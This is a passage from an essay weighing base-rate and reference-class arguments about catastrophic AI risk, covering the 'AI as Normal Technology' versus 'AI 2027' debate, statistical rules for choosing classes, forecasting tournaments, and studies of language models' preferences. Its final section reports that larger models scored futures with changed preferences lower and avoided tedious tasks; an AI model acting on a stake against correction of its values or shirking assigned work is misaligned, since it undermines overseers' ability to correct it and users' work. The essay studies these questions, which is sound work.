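Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could show that it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to help much. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and repeat their view that it has no useful reference class. They compare AI with electricity to show how technologies spread, and do not derive a probability of disaster from the comparison.

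The AI Futures Project finds the distinction incoherent. It argues that someone with perfect foreknowledge would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also disagree about it, with a quarter of them below 16% and a quarter above 40% for a nuclear war before 2050. The reply then cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in March 2020 described two schools of thought on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project anticipates the complaint that it could as easily have picked the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, and answers that it asks only that nobody treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. That request is reasonable, but setting one pandemic against one comet is more reference class tennis and doesn't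 show that the worriers are right about AI.

The sixth thesis is of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is useless to plan for whatever follows the world they describe, just as it would have been useless to try to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They don't say when that would be, but the AI Futures Project guesses that they have fifty to a hundred years in mind. It thinks some modest preparation would be worthwhile even then, since people now regret that earlier generations were careless with antibiotics.

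Both theses concern how to act under uncertainty and how much people today owe future generations. The fourth step of the argument against reference classes omits these questions. It also omits how well society would respond. Evidence about AI would narrow the disagreement only by reducing the uncertainty.

### The conditional that both camps accept

In July 2025 three of the people involved spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. In November the two camps published their shared views in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, wrote the first draft.

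It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Both camps agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology and mostly function as a tool. The *AI 2027* camp adds that AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier, as strong AGI gets close. Both camps also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or ceased to be useful.

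So they accept the same conditional and disagree about whether its condition will be met. Write *S* for strong AGI arriving within the decade. Then

P(not normal) = P(not normal | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(not normal | no *S*) × P(no *S*).

Both camps put the first factor close to one and the third close to zero, so each side's forecast for the decade almost equals its P(*S*). *AI 2027* puts that above one half. The median dates were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland, each two to four years later than the median he gave when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

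This is less agreement than it looks. The conditional is close to true by definition, because a system that does everything people do, faster and cheaper, could hardly affect work the way electricity did. "Not normal" also doesn't mean "catastrophic". Ruth and Omar shared a figure for the danger of uncorrectable goals, but the real camps have not agreed on one. They do agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not run critical systems by itself. But *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but not essential.

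P(*S*) depends in turn on where strong AGI would come from. As described in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in *AI 2027* comes out of a research laboratory working in relative isolation, while progress in *AI as Normal Technology* comes from a back-and-forth between research and everyday use. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so that no laboratory could finish building it alone. The crux is therefore whether AI that automates AI research can acquire inside a laboratory the abilities that other systems have had to learn in the world. This is a difficult question about AI, and calling AI "normal" or "abnormal" doesn't help answer it.

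The next few years may not settle the question either, because the two camps expect them to look similar. In 2025, both thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They disagree about what a high score means. The *AI 2027* authors count some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the benchmarks measure how well AI can do the jobs they resemble.

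### From "gradual" to "normal"

Critics of the essay say that its case for slow change does not justify the word "normal", because slow change can still be enormous. In an interview with Narayanan, Persuasion (2026) granted that AI's effects might take decades and that institutions would shape them, but still found something on the scale of electricity "pretty abnormal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, starts from another interview, in which Narayanan seemed to describe a fairly near future where human chief executives hand most big decisions to AI systems. The post argues that such systems would have to think and generalise about as well as people do, and that it is odd to call that normal.

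How fast firms adopt AI does not show whether the AI they have adopted by 2050 will pursue aims that nobody intended. To conclude from gradual impact that AI is continuous with past technology, the essay also needs its claim about control, which the history of adoption does little to support.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but it would not have signaled that they were rejecting the exceptionalism of the superintelligence view. They also say that their framework applies only up to a horizon, beyond which aspects of it may need revision. This meets the objection, but it limits the label to a period whose length they don't state.

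A German-speaking reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal. The guide gives reason to ask this, since it calls the thesis "almost tautological" to those who share it. It also says that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis, because the argument concerns what happens after a breakthrough. Still, the essay makes predictions that could fail, such as those about forecasting and persuasion, and in the joint statement its authors named an event that would count as failure.

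### Exempting AI from history

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite complaint about the other camp, whose outlook they call exceptionalism. The worry is that its premise can be used to dismiss any contrary evidence. If someone points out that red tape has slowed every earlier technology, the AI Futures Project can reply that a superintelligence would help companies persuade bureaucracies to cut it. If the same answer is available for factories, experiments and laws, then no fact about earlier technologies can count against the forecast.

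This objection applies only partly to the AI Futures Project. It draws freely on history, from Tetlock's forecasters to the pandemic, to argue that present limits tend to be overcome. One reader who agreed with its conclusion thought these examples counted against it, since Einstein was not exponentially cleverer than Newton and athletes improve by smaller and smaller margins. The reader suggested showing that AI improves differently, for instance because it depends on how many transistors fit in a building, a limit much further off than the limit on muscle strength. That argument would rest on facts about AI and would not require exempting AI from history.

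AI 2027 also gives dates, and its prediction of two to ten years will have been wrong if AI has not begun to improve itself by 2035. Its authors have already moved their medians back, partly because of events, which they would have had no reason to do if their premise were closed to evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have committed themselves less on timing. The next step in AI 2027, from self-improvement to a superintelligence that gets past every obstacle, is still protected from testing, because by the time anyone could observe it, the warning would have come too late.

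### What each side has said since

In May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), he agreed with them on jobs, because growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed exposed. They say he thought AI abnormal on safety, because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee.

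Their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separates two arguments that the label "normal technology" had combined. Slow diffusion explains why jobs change slowly, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to strengthen the defence. So a technology can be normal in its effects on work and still need a separate argument about weapons.

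Kapoor and Narayanan use the same method on a comparison they dislike. Some people want governments to restrict AI as they restrict nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls worked, to the extent they did, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The core techniques of AI, they say, are widely known, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They reject the reference class by naming the fact that made the old policy possible and denying that AI shares it. Someone who thinks advanced chips play the role of enriched uranium can dispute that denial directly.

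Their position has been least steady on recursive self-improvement. In remarks that O'Reilly published in 2025, Narayanan said that its arrival would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In a footnote to the guide that September, they admitted that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His newsletter's post on the talk gives recursive self-improvement as an example of how a discontinuity could come about.

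The three statements are compatible, since a person can think an event is unlikely to matter and still name it as the thing that would prove them wrong. But the emphasis has shifted, and the condition Narayanan now attaches to his label is close to the one the AI Futures Project's whole case rests on. He does not expect it to be met, and part of the keynote explains why he is "not losing sleep" over it. According to *At a glance*, the list of essays on their site, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies in August 2026 under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

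## Choosing or combining classes without deciding what AI is

Neither camp in the last section got its view of catastrophe from a base rate. Someone who still wants to use base rates could choose the reference class by a rule. If some rule required no view about what AI will want or be able to do, the fifth step of the argument would be wrong, because people who disagree about AI could all follow the rule and accept the resulting number.

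Philosophers, statisticians and forecasters have proposed rules of this kind for other purposes, and several of them work well there.

### The narrowest class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his 1949 example of a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis. Reichenbach says we should look up the death rate among 21-year-olds with tuberculosis and ignore facts that make no difference, such as the man's initials.

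This works because there are plenty of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) uses a harder case, which AI researchers call the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Reichenbach would have us look at Quaker Republicans. A comment under the Less Wrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* likewise advises anyone caught between rival classes to take the cases that belong to both.

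Without a survey of Quaker Republicans, we may learn almost nothing about them from the two base rates. Suppose a town has 100 Quakers, of whom 90 are pacifists, and 1,000 Republicans, of whom 100 are pacifists. Ten people are both Quakers and Republicans. They could be the ten Quakers who are not pacifists, or they could all be pacifists, so the rate of pacifism among them could be anything from 0% to 100%.

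Philosophers who follow Reichenbach usually say that we should draw no conclusion in such a case, but *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often draw a reasonable and informative one. That may be right for Nixon, if being a Quaker and being a Republican have separate effects that we can weigh against each other. But any such estimate needs an assumption about how the two features combine. Animals have goals but limited bodies and brains, while inventions gain new abilities every year but have no goals. People fear an AI that has both goals and growing abilities, and nobody has observed that combination.

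The narrowest class that contains superhuman AI is empty, so we have to widen it until it has members. We could drop the requirement that people made the thing, which brings in animals, or the requirement that it has goals of its own, which brings in inventions. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which requirement to drop, because it ranks two classes only when one lies inside the other, and neither of these does.

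AI systems form a class within the class of inventions that has many members and includes superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff took the frequency of "critical" incidents involving AI so far, estimated how likely such an incident would be to kill eight billion people, and got about 0.07%. No incident has come anywhere near that death toll, so the figure depends on the shape of the curve he assumed, and he calls the fit poor. A forecaster who uses the figure must also assume that a superhuman system will be about as dangerous as a chatbot or a spam filter. By Reichenbach's standard, the forecaster may ignore the difference in capability only if it is irrelevant, as a man's initials would be.

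### Dividing until nothing more matters

The philosopher Wesley Salmon built a whole theory on the idea of relevant facts. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, was trying to say what it takes to explain an event, and thought the answer lay in facts that change its probability, even if the probability stays low. *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* gives his later definition of the class we should aim for. Take a class *A* and an outcome *B*, and divide *A* into subclasses *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The division is relevant if, for at least one of them,

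P(*B* | *A* and *C*ᵢ) ≠ P(*B* | *A*).

A class is homogeneous if no relevant division of it changes the rate of the outcome. Fifty-year-old men are not a homogeneous class for dying within ten years, because smokers and non-smokers die at different rates. An insurer could keep dividing them by facts such as blood pressure and income until further facts made no difference. The insurer's first description of the customer would then no longer matter.

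The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts two descriptions in the same cell whenever they give the outcome the same probability. For Ruth and Omar, "a tool with uncorrectable goals" and "a species with uncorrectable goals" belong in one cell, so the labels "tool" and "species" don't affect the grouping, just as they didn't affect their forecasts.

Salmon's definition describes the right class well but does not help us find it. To use it, we would have to know which properties change the chance of catastrophe and whether AI will have them. Ruth and Omar agree on which properties matter but disagree on whether AI will have them, so they would put AI in different cells.

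Salmon distinguished classes that really are homogeneous from classes that are homogeneous only as far as we know. We can check whether a class is of the second kind, but the less we know, the more easily a class passes. Someone who has never thought about goals or capabilities knows of no way to divide the class of inventions, so for that person the class passes, and learning more about AI could only make it fail.

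Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, points out that a class is certainly homogeneous if none of its members has the outcome, because every subclass then has a rate of zero. No past invention has caused human extinction, so the class of past inventions is homogeneous. But AI belongs to the class of all inventions, including future ones, and that class is homogeneous only if no future invention causes extinction either (or if every future one is equally likely to). We would therefore need to forecast whether future inventions will cause extinction before we could check that the class is homogeneous.

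### Letting the data choose

Edward Cheng, a law professor, hoped that statistics could settle arguments about reference classes in court. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer wants her risk before the spill to look small, and compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company's lawyer points out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. Both lawyers propose plausible classes, which conflict, because a jury would see through an arbitrary one, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her.

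Cheng's solution is to treat a reference class as a statistical model. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may miss something, but a curve that bends to pass close to every point will mostly fit accidents in the data and do worse with new students. Statisticians have criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. Cheng argues that a class that is too narrow is like the wiggly curve and one that is too broad is like an overly simple line, so the same criteria can compare classes.

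He admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but says courts don't need it because a jury only has to decide which side's class is better. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the full essay, offers this as a framework for litigants to present and contest statistical evidence. It should suit the dispute about AI, where each side also proposes its own class.

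We can try it with a common criterion, the Akaike Information Criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the highest probability the model can give to the data. The model with the lowest score is preferred. None of the 81 threatening inventions in Freitas-Groff's longest count caused extinction. A model with a single rate for all of them fits perfectly when that rate is zero, so *L* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the score is 2. A model with separate rates for weapons and other inventions also fits perfectly but scores 4, and each further division adds 2 to the score without improving the fit.

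The criterion always selects the broadest class, because no extinctions have happened that a narrower class could help explain. (The usual justification for this criterion does not hold when the estimated rate is zero, but any criterion that penalises complexity would give the same ranking.) The chemical spill case is different because many women in each class have had cancer.

The method works for extinctions of other species, because those have happened. Suppose 70 of 100 large animal species died out where humans arrived suddenly, and 20 of 100 where humans had evolved alongside them. These numbers are invented but close to the real pattern. One rate for all 200 species scores about 277, and two rates score about 226. Lower is better, and the gap is large enough to give a forecaster good reason to treat sudden arrivals separately. We can learn this about animals without an opinion on AI.

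The dispute is over whether to use the animals or the inventions, and the criterion can't compare models fitted to different data. A statistician could try to get round this by putting both into one table, with columns for whether people made the newcomer, whether it had aims of its own, and whether those already there died out. But every animal in the table has aims and was not made by people, and every invention was made by people and has no aims. The table would show that the animals are more dangerous, but it could not show whether this is because they have aims or because nobody made them.

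An AI with its own aims is like an animal in having aims and like an invention in being made by people. It belongs with the animals if aims cause the danger, and with the inventions if being made by people keeps things safe. Both explanations fit every past case equally well.

Some statisticians avoid choosing a class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* recommends multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within many overlapping classes at once. An insurer's forecasts would have to be right on average for smokers, runners, men and every combination the insurer can check. This prevents two models from matching the statistics equally well while giving the same person very different risks. Like Franklin's proposal to choose the features that help with prediction, multicalibration needs past outcomes, and there are none for superhuman AI.

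Even when there are outcomes to fit, the preference for simple models depends on facts about the subject. *The Material Theory of Induction* uses the Akaike criterion to argue that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. With students' grades, the background fact is that illness, luck and bad teachers scatter the results, so a model shouldn't fit every point exactly. It is hard to say what the equivalent fact would be for AI. Answering that new technologies generally resemble old ones would assume the claim in dispute.

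*The Outside View isn't magic*, another Less Wrong post, advises people who are playing reference class tennis to look for a model with enough variables and data that they no longer need the class. I think this lesson applies to all these methods. The post's example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a minister rewards schools for test scores, the schools find ways to raise the scores without teaching better. We don't need to argue about whether setting interest rates to raise GDP belongs in the same class, because we know why the law holds. It applies when the people who control the measure gain by gaming it, and no single shoe factory gains by distorting its sales to change the central bank's policy. For AI, the model would have to explain where goals come from.

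### Averaging several classes

If no method can pick one class, a forecaster might use several. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, recommended this in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. In his example, a first-time visitor to San Francisco chooses a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual preference for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted their enjoyment. They then adjust for anything special. If they have just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, the reviews will be of little use. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" hides that somebody chose a class.

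The diner can learn the weights from earlier meals, but nobody can learn them for AI, so they have to come from a judgement of how similar AI is to each class. *Combining Forecasts* illustrates this with a forecast of whether a book called *Will* would stay in the top three of a list. It gives each class a mark out of ten, based on how many cases the class contains and how much they resemble *Will*. The class with the most cases resembles *Will* least, and one of the closer classes has only two members. AI has the same problem, except that its closest class has no members.

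Suppose Ruth and Omar agree to take a weighted average of three of Freitas-Groff's classes. Ruth gives inventions 70% of the weight, known threats 25% and species 5%. Omar gives species 70%, inventions 25% and known threats 5%. Using the average figure for each class, Ruth gets 3.1% and Omar gets 5.7%. Their forecasts differed by a factor of seventeen when they forecast from goals, and now they differ by a factor of less than two.

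The result of combining the classes depends on which figure Ruth and Omar take from each one. If Ruth counts the inventions singly and Omar uses the figure for very large animals that met humans, Ruth gets about 0.8% and Omar about 48%. Each can defend that choice by saying what AI will be like, so they face the same dispute when choosing the figures as when choosing the weights.

There is also a technical reason to be careful with averages. A comment under Muehlhauser's post cites research on why a standard method of averaging statistical models often does worse than cruder ones. The method allows for uncertainty about which model is right, but assumes that exactly one is. A version that considers mixtures of models did better in tests. AI might well be a mixture, with the origins of an invention and some of the behaviour of an animal. But the improved version needs outcomes to determine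 which mixture works, so it can't help here.

Robin Hanson, quoted by Muehlhauser, suggests instead that because new categories are easy to invent, we should think about distant and unfamiliar things using categories that have already proved useful for familiar things, ideally to a large community working on related problems. This sensible filter would remove the two-member class that Yudkowsky offered half in jest. But it would keep both of the disputed categories, because economists have long found "technology" useful and ecologists have found "species" useful for even longer.

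Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that the spread of the base rates can still mark out a reasonable range, and his argument is strongest here. His ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. He concludes that worrying about AI is not "Pascal's mugging", where someone demands that you act on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. He also concludes that most of the classes don't support a better than even chance of doom.

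The first conclusion is fairly solid. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion has to point to something about AI that makes it safer than nearly everything Freitas-Groff looked at, including asteroids. The second is weaker because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest figure in it, so the method rules out very high answers before anyone has looked at the evidence. People who put the risk at 90% think AI is not an average member of any of these classes, because it will have more of whatever made humans dangerous to mammoths.

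The base rate still matters after the evidence comes in. Freitas-Groff suggests starting with a base rate and then asking how much more likely the evidence would be if AI were dangerous than if it were safe. Suppose some finding is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Someone who started at 4%, the top of his range of averages, would go up to 29%, while someone who started at 0.03%, the bottom, would go up to 0.3%. They would agree about the finding, but their estimates would still be about a hundred times apart. So people who want evidence to settle the dispute can't ignore base rates, because the amount of evidence they need depends on the base rate.

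### Classes made of predictions

Another approach looks at the predictions people make about AI, which doesn't require deciding what AI is. Everyone agrees that some people predict AI will transform or destroy the world, so we could ask how often such predictions come true.

taw did this in 2010 in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the post that Yudkowsky was answering when he named reference class tennis. Besides beliefs in a coming new world, taw gave a success rate of 0% to beliefs in almost omnipotent beings and to promises of eternal life, and used the last class against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them). taw gave readers three options. They could accept the low probability, find a convincing class in which these things were likely, or describe the situations in which the outside view fails and explain how they could still make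 reliable predictions.

Commenters immediately tried the second option. One proposed putting cryonics in the class of technologies that let people recover from what doctors used to call irreversible death, such as heart transplants and cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The same commenter then objected that these examples all concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he gave a success rate of zero.

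He also summarised taw's rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time", and raised the serious objection that it would have ruled out the aeroplane. Another commenter asked whether we have any better grounds for ruling out perpetual motion machines, which nobody has ever built. We do, because physics gives us a reason to think they are impossible, whereas birds had shown that something heavier than air could fly. The two classes had the same record before 1903, but people could tell them apart by looking at how the machines were supposed to work.

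taw replied that unusual events do happen but are extremely hard to predict reliably, and that people find them easy to explain afterwards. His example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which he said nobody had predicted, apart from those who predicted it every year. A commenter answered that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had expected it within ten years. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this, and the commenter thought probably not. This is a good illustration of how hard it is to count predictions, because we remember the ones that suit us and most people never write theirs down.

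Other commenters pointed to cases where the past had been a good guide for decades. For example, people have repeatedly expected a resource to run out and economic growth to stop, but growth has continued. Yudkowsky accepted these cases but suspected they were cherry-picked, since one could as easily list nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet as counterexamples.

Hanson had proposed a more careful version in 2005. He wanted to collect cases in which someone predicted an event and said that no existing event was similar to it. We could then see what fraction of the events happened and how long they took, and use other features of the predictions to refine the estimate.

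Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had chosen this class with a good idea of what he would find in it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". No existing source lists the cases, so whoever collected them would have to decide what counts, and would tend to remember successes or failures depending on what they wanted to show.

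Hanson stood by his crude outside views, but he agreed that dropping cases can bias the result if people drop them because they know how it will change. A practical remedy is to write the rules for including cases in advance and have someone who doesn't know the purpose collect them. Yudkowsky's complaint about bias would then be much weaker, but nobody seems to have done this for Hanson's class.

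The remedy would not settle how much we can learn about AI from the class. A blind and careful count of failed prophecies would include many by people who relied on scripture, and their failures would be an odd reason to lower our estimate of a danger from machines. The count is informative to the extent that people who predict AI catastrophe do so as the earlier prophets did, out of fear or hope. *The Outside View isn't magic* defends prediction classes on this ground, arguing that outside views about human bias can hold across very different eras because they only require people to be biased in the same way. Its example is doctors, who were authoritative, educated and mostly useless for much of history.

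People can also use the same approach to argue the opposite. In comments on *In defense of the outside view*, a writer puts Yudkowsky in a class of people who have announced that AI is coming, and compares AI with flying cars. Someone worried about AI could instead collect the safety assurances that makers of dangerous products have given. LeCun's confidence in guardrails would fit that class just as naturally.

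These classes do avoid the argument's third step, because everyone can agree that something is a prediction without saying what AI will want. They are most useful to someone who can't judge the arguments directly, just as a patient who can't read a scan is wise to ask how often the doctor has been right. Once we can examine the reasons for a prediction, knowing which class of predictions it belongs to adds much less.

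### Forecasters who start from base rates

The last option is to choose the forecasters and let them choose the classes. As Freitas-Groff notes, the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. If people who work this way have been right about many other things, we might trust their forecast for AI without knowing which class they used.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The sceptics in the later adversarial collaboration had given their low forecasts for AI in this tournament. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasons.

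| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The groups still disagreed widely after months of discussion. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and nobody could ever confirm the one about human extinction. But the tournament also asked about events in the next few years, and in September 2025 the institute published an assessment of the questions that had been resolved by then. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

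Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Four of the questions concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

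This counts against Hanson's claim that a crude outside view usually beats an inside one, at least for AI, because the people best known for using base rates did worse than the people who knew the field. Their errors on the four questions are probably closer to one mistake than four, since faster progress than expected would have made them wrong on all of them. They may also have used a poor base rate, and extending the recent trend in test scores may have done better.

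Whether we can conclude that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is also too low depends on how they reached it. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. Suppose a superforecaster agrees, and believes that extinction can happen only if AI gets that far. Raising the 90% to 100% would then raise the 0.38% to only 0.42%.

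The larger effect of faster progress is that such systems arrive sooner. If a forecaster had expected them in 2080 and now expects them in 2035, the systems would exist for 65 years of this century instead of 20. If the danger is the same every year, the estimated risk rises from 0.38% to about 1.2%. People would also have less time to prepare, which could raise the risk further. A superforecaster ought to make these corrections, but the result is still some way below the experts' 3%.

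The rest of the gap probably concerns what goals AI will have, how well people will respond and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The test results give little evidence on these questions. A system that solves a geometry problem gets the same mark whether or not it has goals that its developers never intended. So the experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to trust them about how soon capable systems will arrive, but only a weak reason to trust them about whether those systems will be hostile. The superforecasters' good record on elections and wars is also only a weak reason to trust them about hostility.

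### How much of the fifth step survives

The fifth step is that base rates cannot settle the disagreement, because each side's number already depends on its answer to the question. It is correct that base rates cannot settle the disagreement about goals. Each rule for choosing a class either yields no members like AI, requires knowing which features of AI matter, or requires past outcomes that do not exist. Averaging across classes replaces the choice of class with a choice of weights.

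The second half is too strong. Predictions and forecasters' records provide numbers that do not depend on a view of AI's goals, and someone who knows nothing else about AI should give them some weight. Scored forecasts have shown that many people were wrong about AI's capabilities. A base rate affects how much evidence a person needs before changing their mind, so two people who start from different base rates can read the same finding about an AI system and reasonably reach very different conclusions.

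## What is known about AI systems' goals and capabilities

When Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tools and agents in 2012, neither could test their claims on the kind of system they had in mind. Researchers can now experiment on AI systems that plan, use other software and work for hours without help, and companies have had to explain some of what these systems did outside experiments. So Ruth and Omar, who disagree about whether AI will have goals that people can't correct, have some evidence to consider.

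Most of what is known concerns large language models, which learn to predict text and then go through further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Here, an agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps in a row. Ruth and Omar are making forecasts about systems more capable than any of these, so it matters to them whether a result gets stronger or weaker as models improve.

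An odd habit that nobody intended does not count as a goal of its own, and neither does a steady aim that somebody assigned.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

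Researchers first looked for circular preferences, such as a model preferring a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a sum of money, and the money to the parrot. Three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would be circular in a quarter of triples of options on average. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

They then gave each outcome a score, or utility, with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

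P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The larger the model, the better the scores predicted choices that the researchers had held back. The largest models also tended to pick their highest-scoring option when they answered freely, for example when the question was which painting to save from a fire. They did so more than 60% of the time.

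OpenAI's GPT-4o gave scores that valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but they also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this last finding does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

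Omar would point out that nobody chose these values and that they became more consistent as models grew, which is what he expects of future AI. Ruth would reply that the models only picked a letter, and nothing happened as a result. Someone who thinks of AI as a successor may notice that the models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same human writing, which would fit Hanson's view that AI inherits much of human culture.

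Consistency also depends on how the researcher asks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices within larger tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared fifteen countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Their choices differed significantly between two settings in 37% of the comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed most often, and the smallest model changed least.

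In a second experiment, the models' broad ranking of fifty outcomes held across the settings, but their exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. If a model treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another when asked plainly, a typical shift would change the ten to about four or twenty-five. The shifts were concentrated in questions about harm, fairness between groups and self-preservation, the topics that matter most for safety. Khan (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) had already warned that survey-style tests of models' cultural values lack such checks, and that a narrow experiment can give an incomplete picture.

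Larger models can be more consistent within a single setting and still change more between settings. Ruth can say that the preferences belong to the task, as the opinions an actor voices belong to the part. Omar can say that people also talk differently at work and at home, and that the broad ranking held. To decide between them, researchers would have to look for an unintended preference that persists across many settings, including ones where acting on it conflicts with what the user wants.

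### Whether the preferences affect what models do

Ruth's objection that the models' choices had no consequences no longer applies to all of this research. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models.

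In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they strongly preferred a set of "leisure" questions to almost everything else. Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

The leisure result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers let the models write freely, then used a language model to devise questions that would elicit similar writing. If a model picks the question whose answer it was already most likely to write, its choice may reflect only which text it predicts most easily. The dislike of tedium is harder to explain this way, because both versions of each task involved the same sort of writing, but a preference for short lists is very different from a goal that threatens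 anyone.

Offering models something they prefer does not seem to motivate them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the earlier kind of experiment on seven models and found equally consistent preferences. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's preference ranking. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

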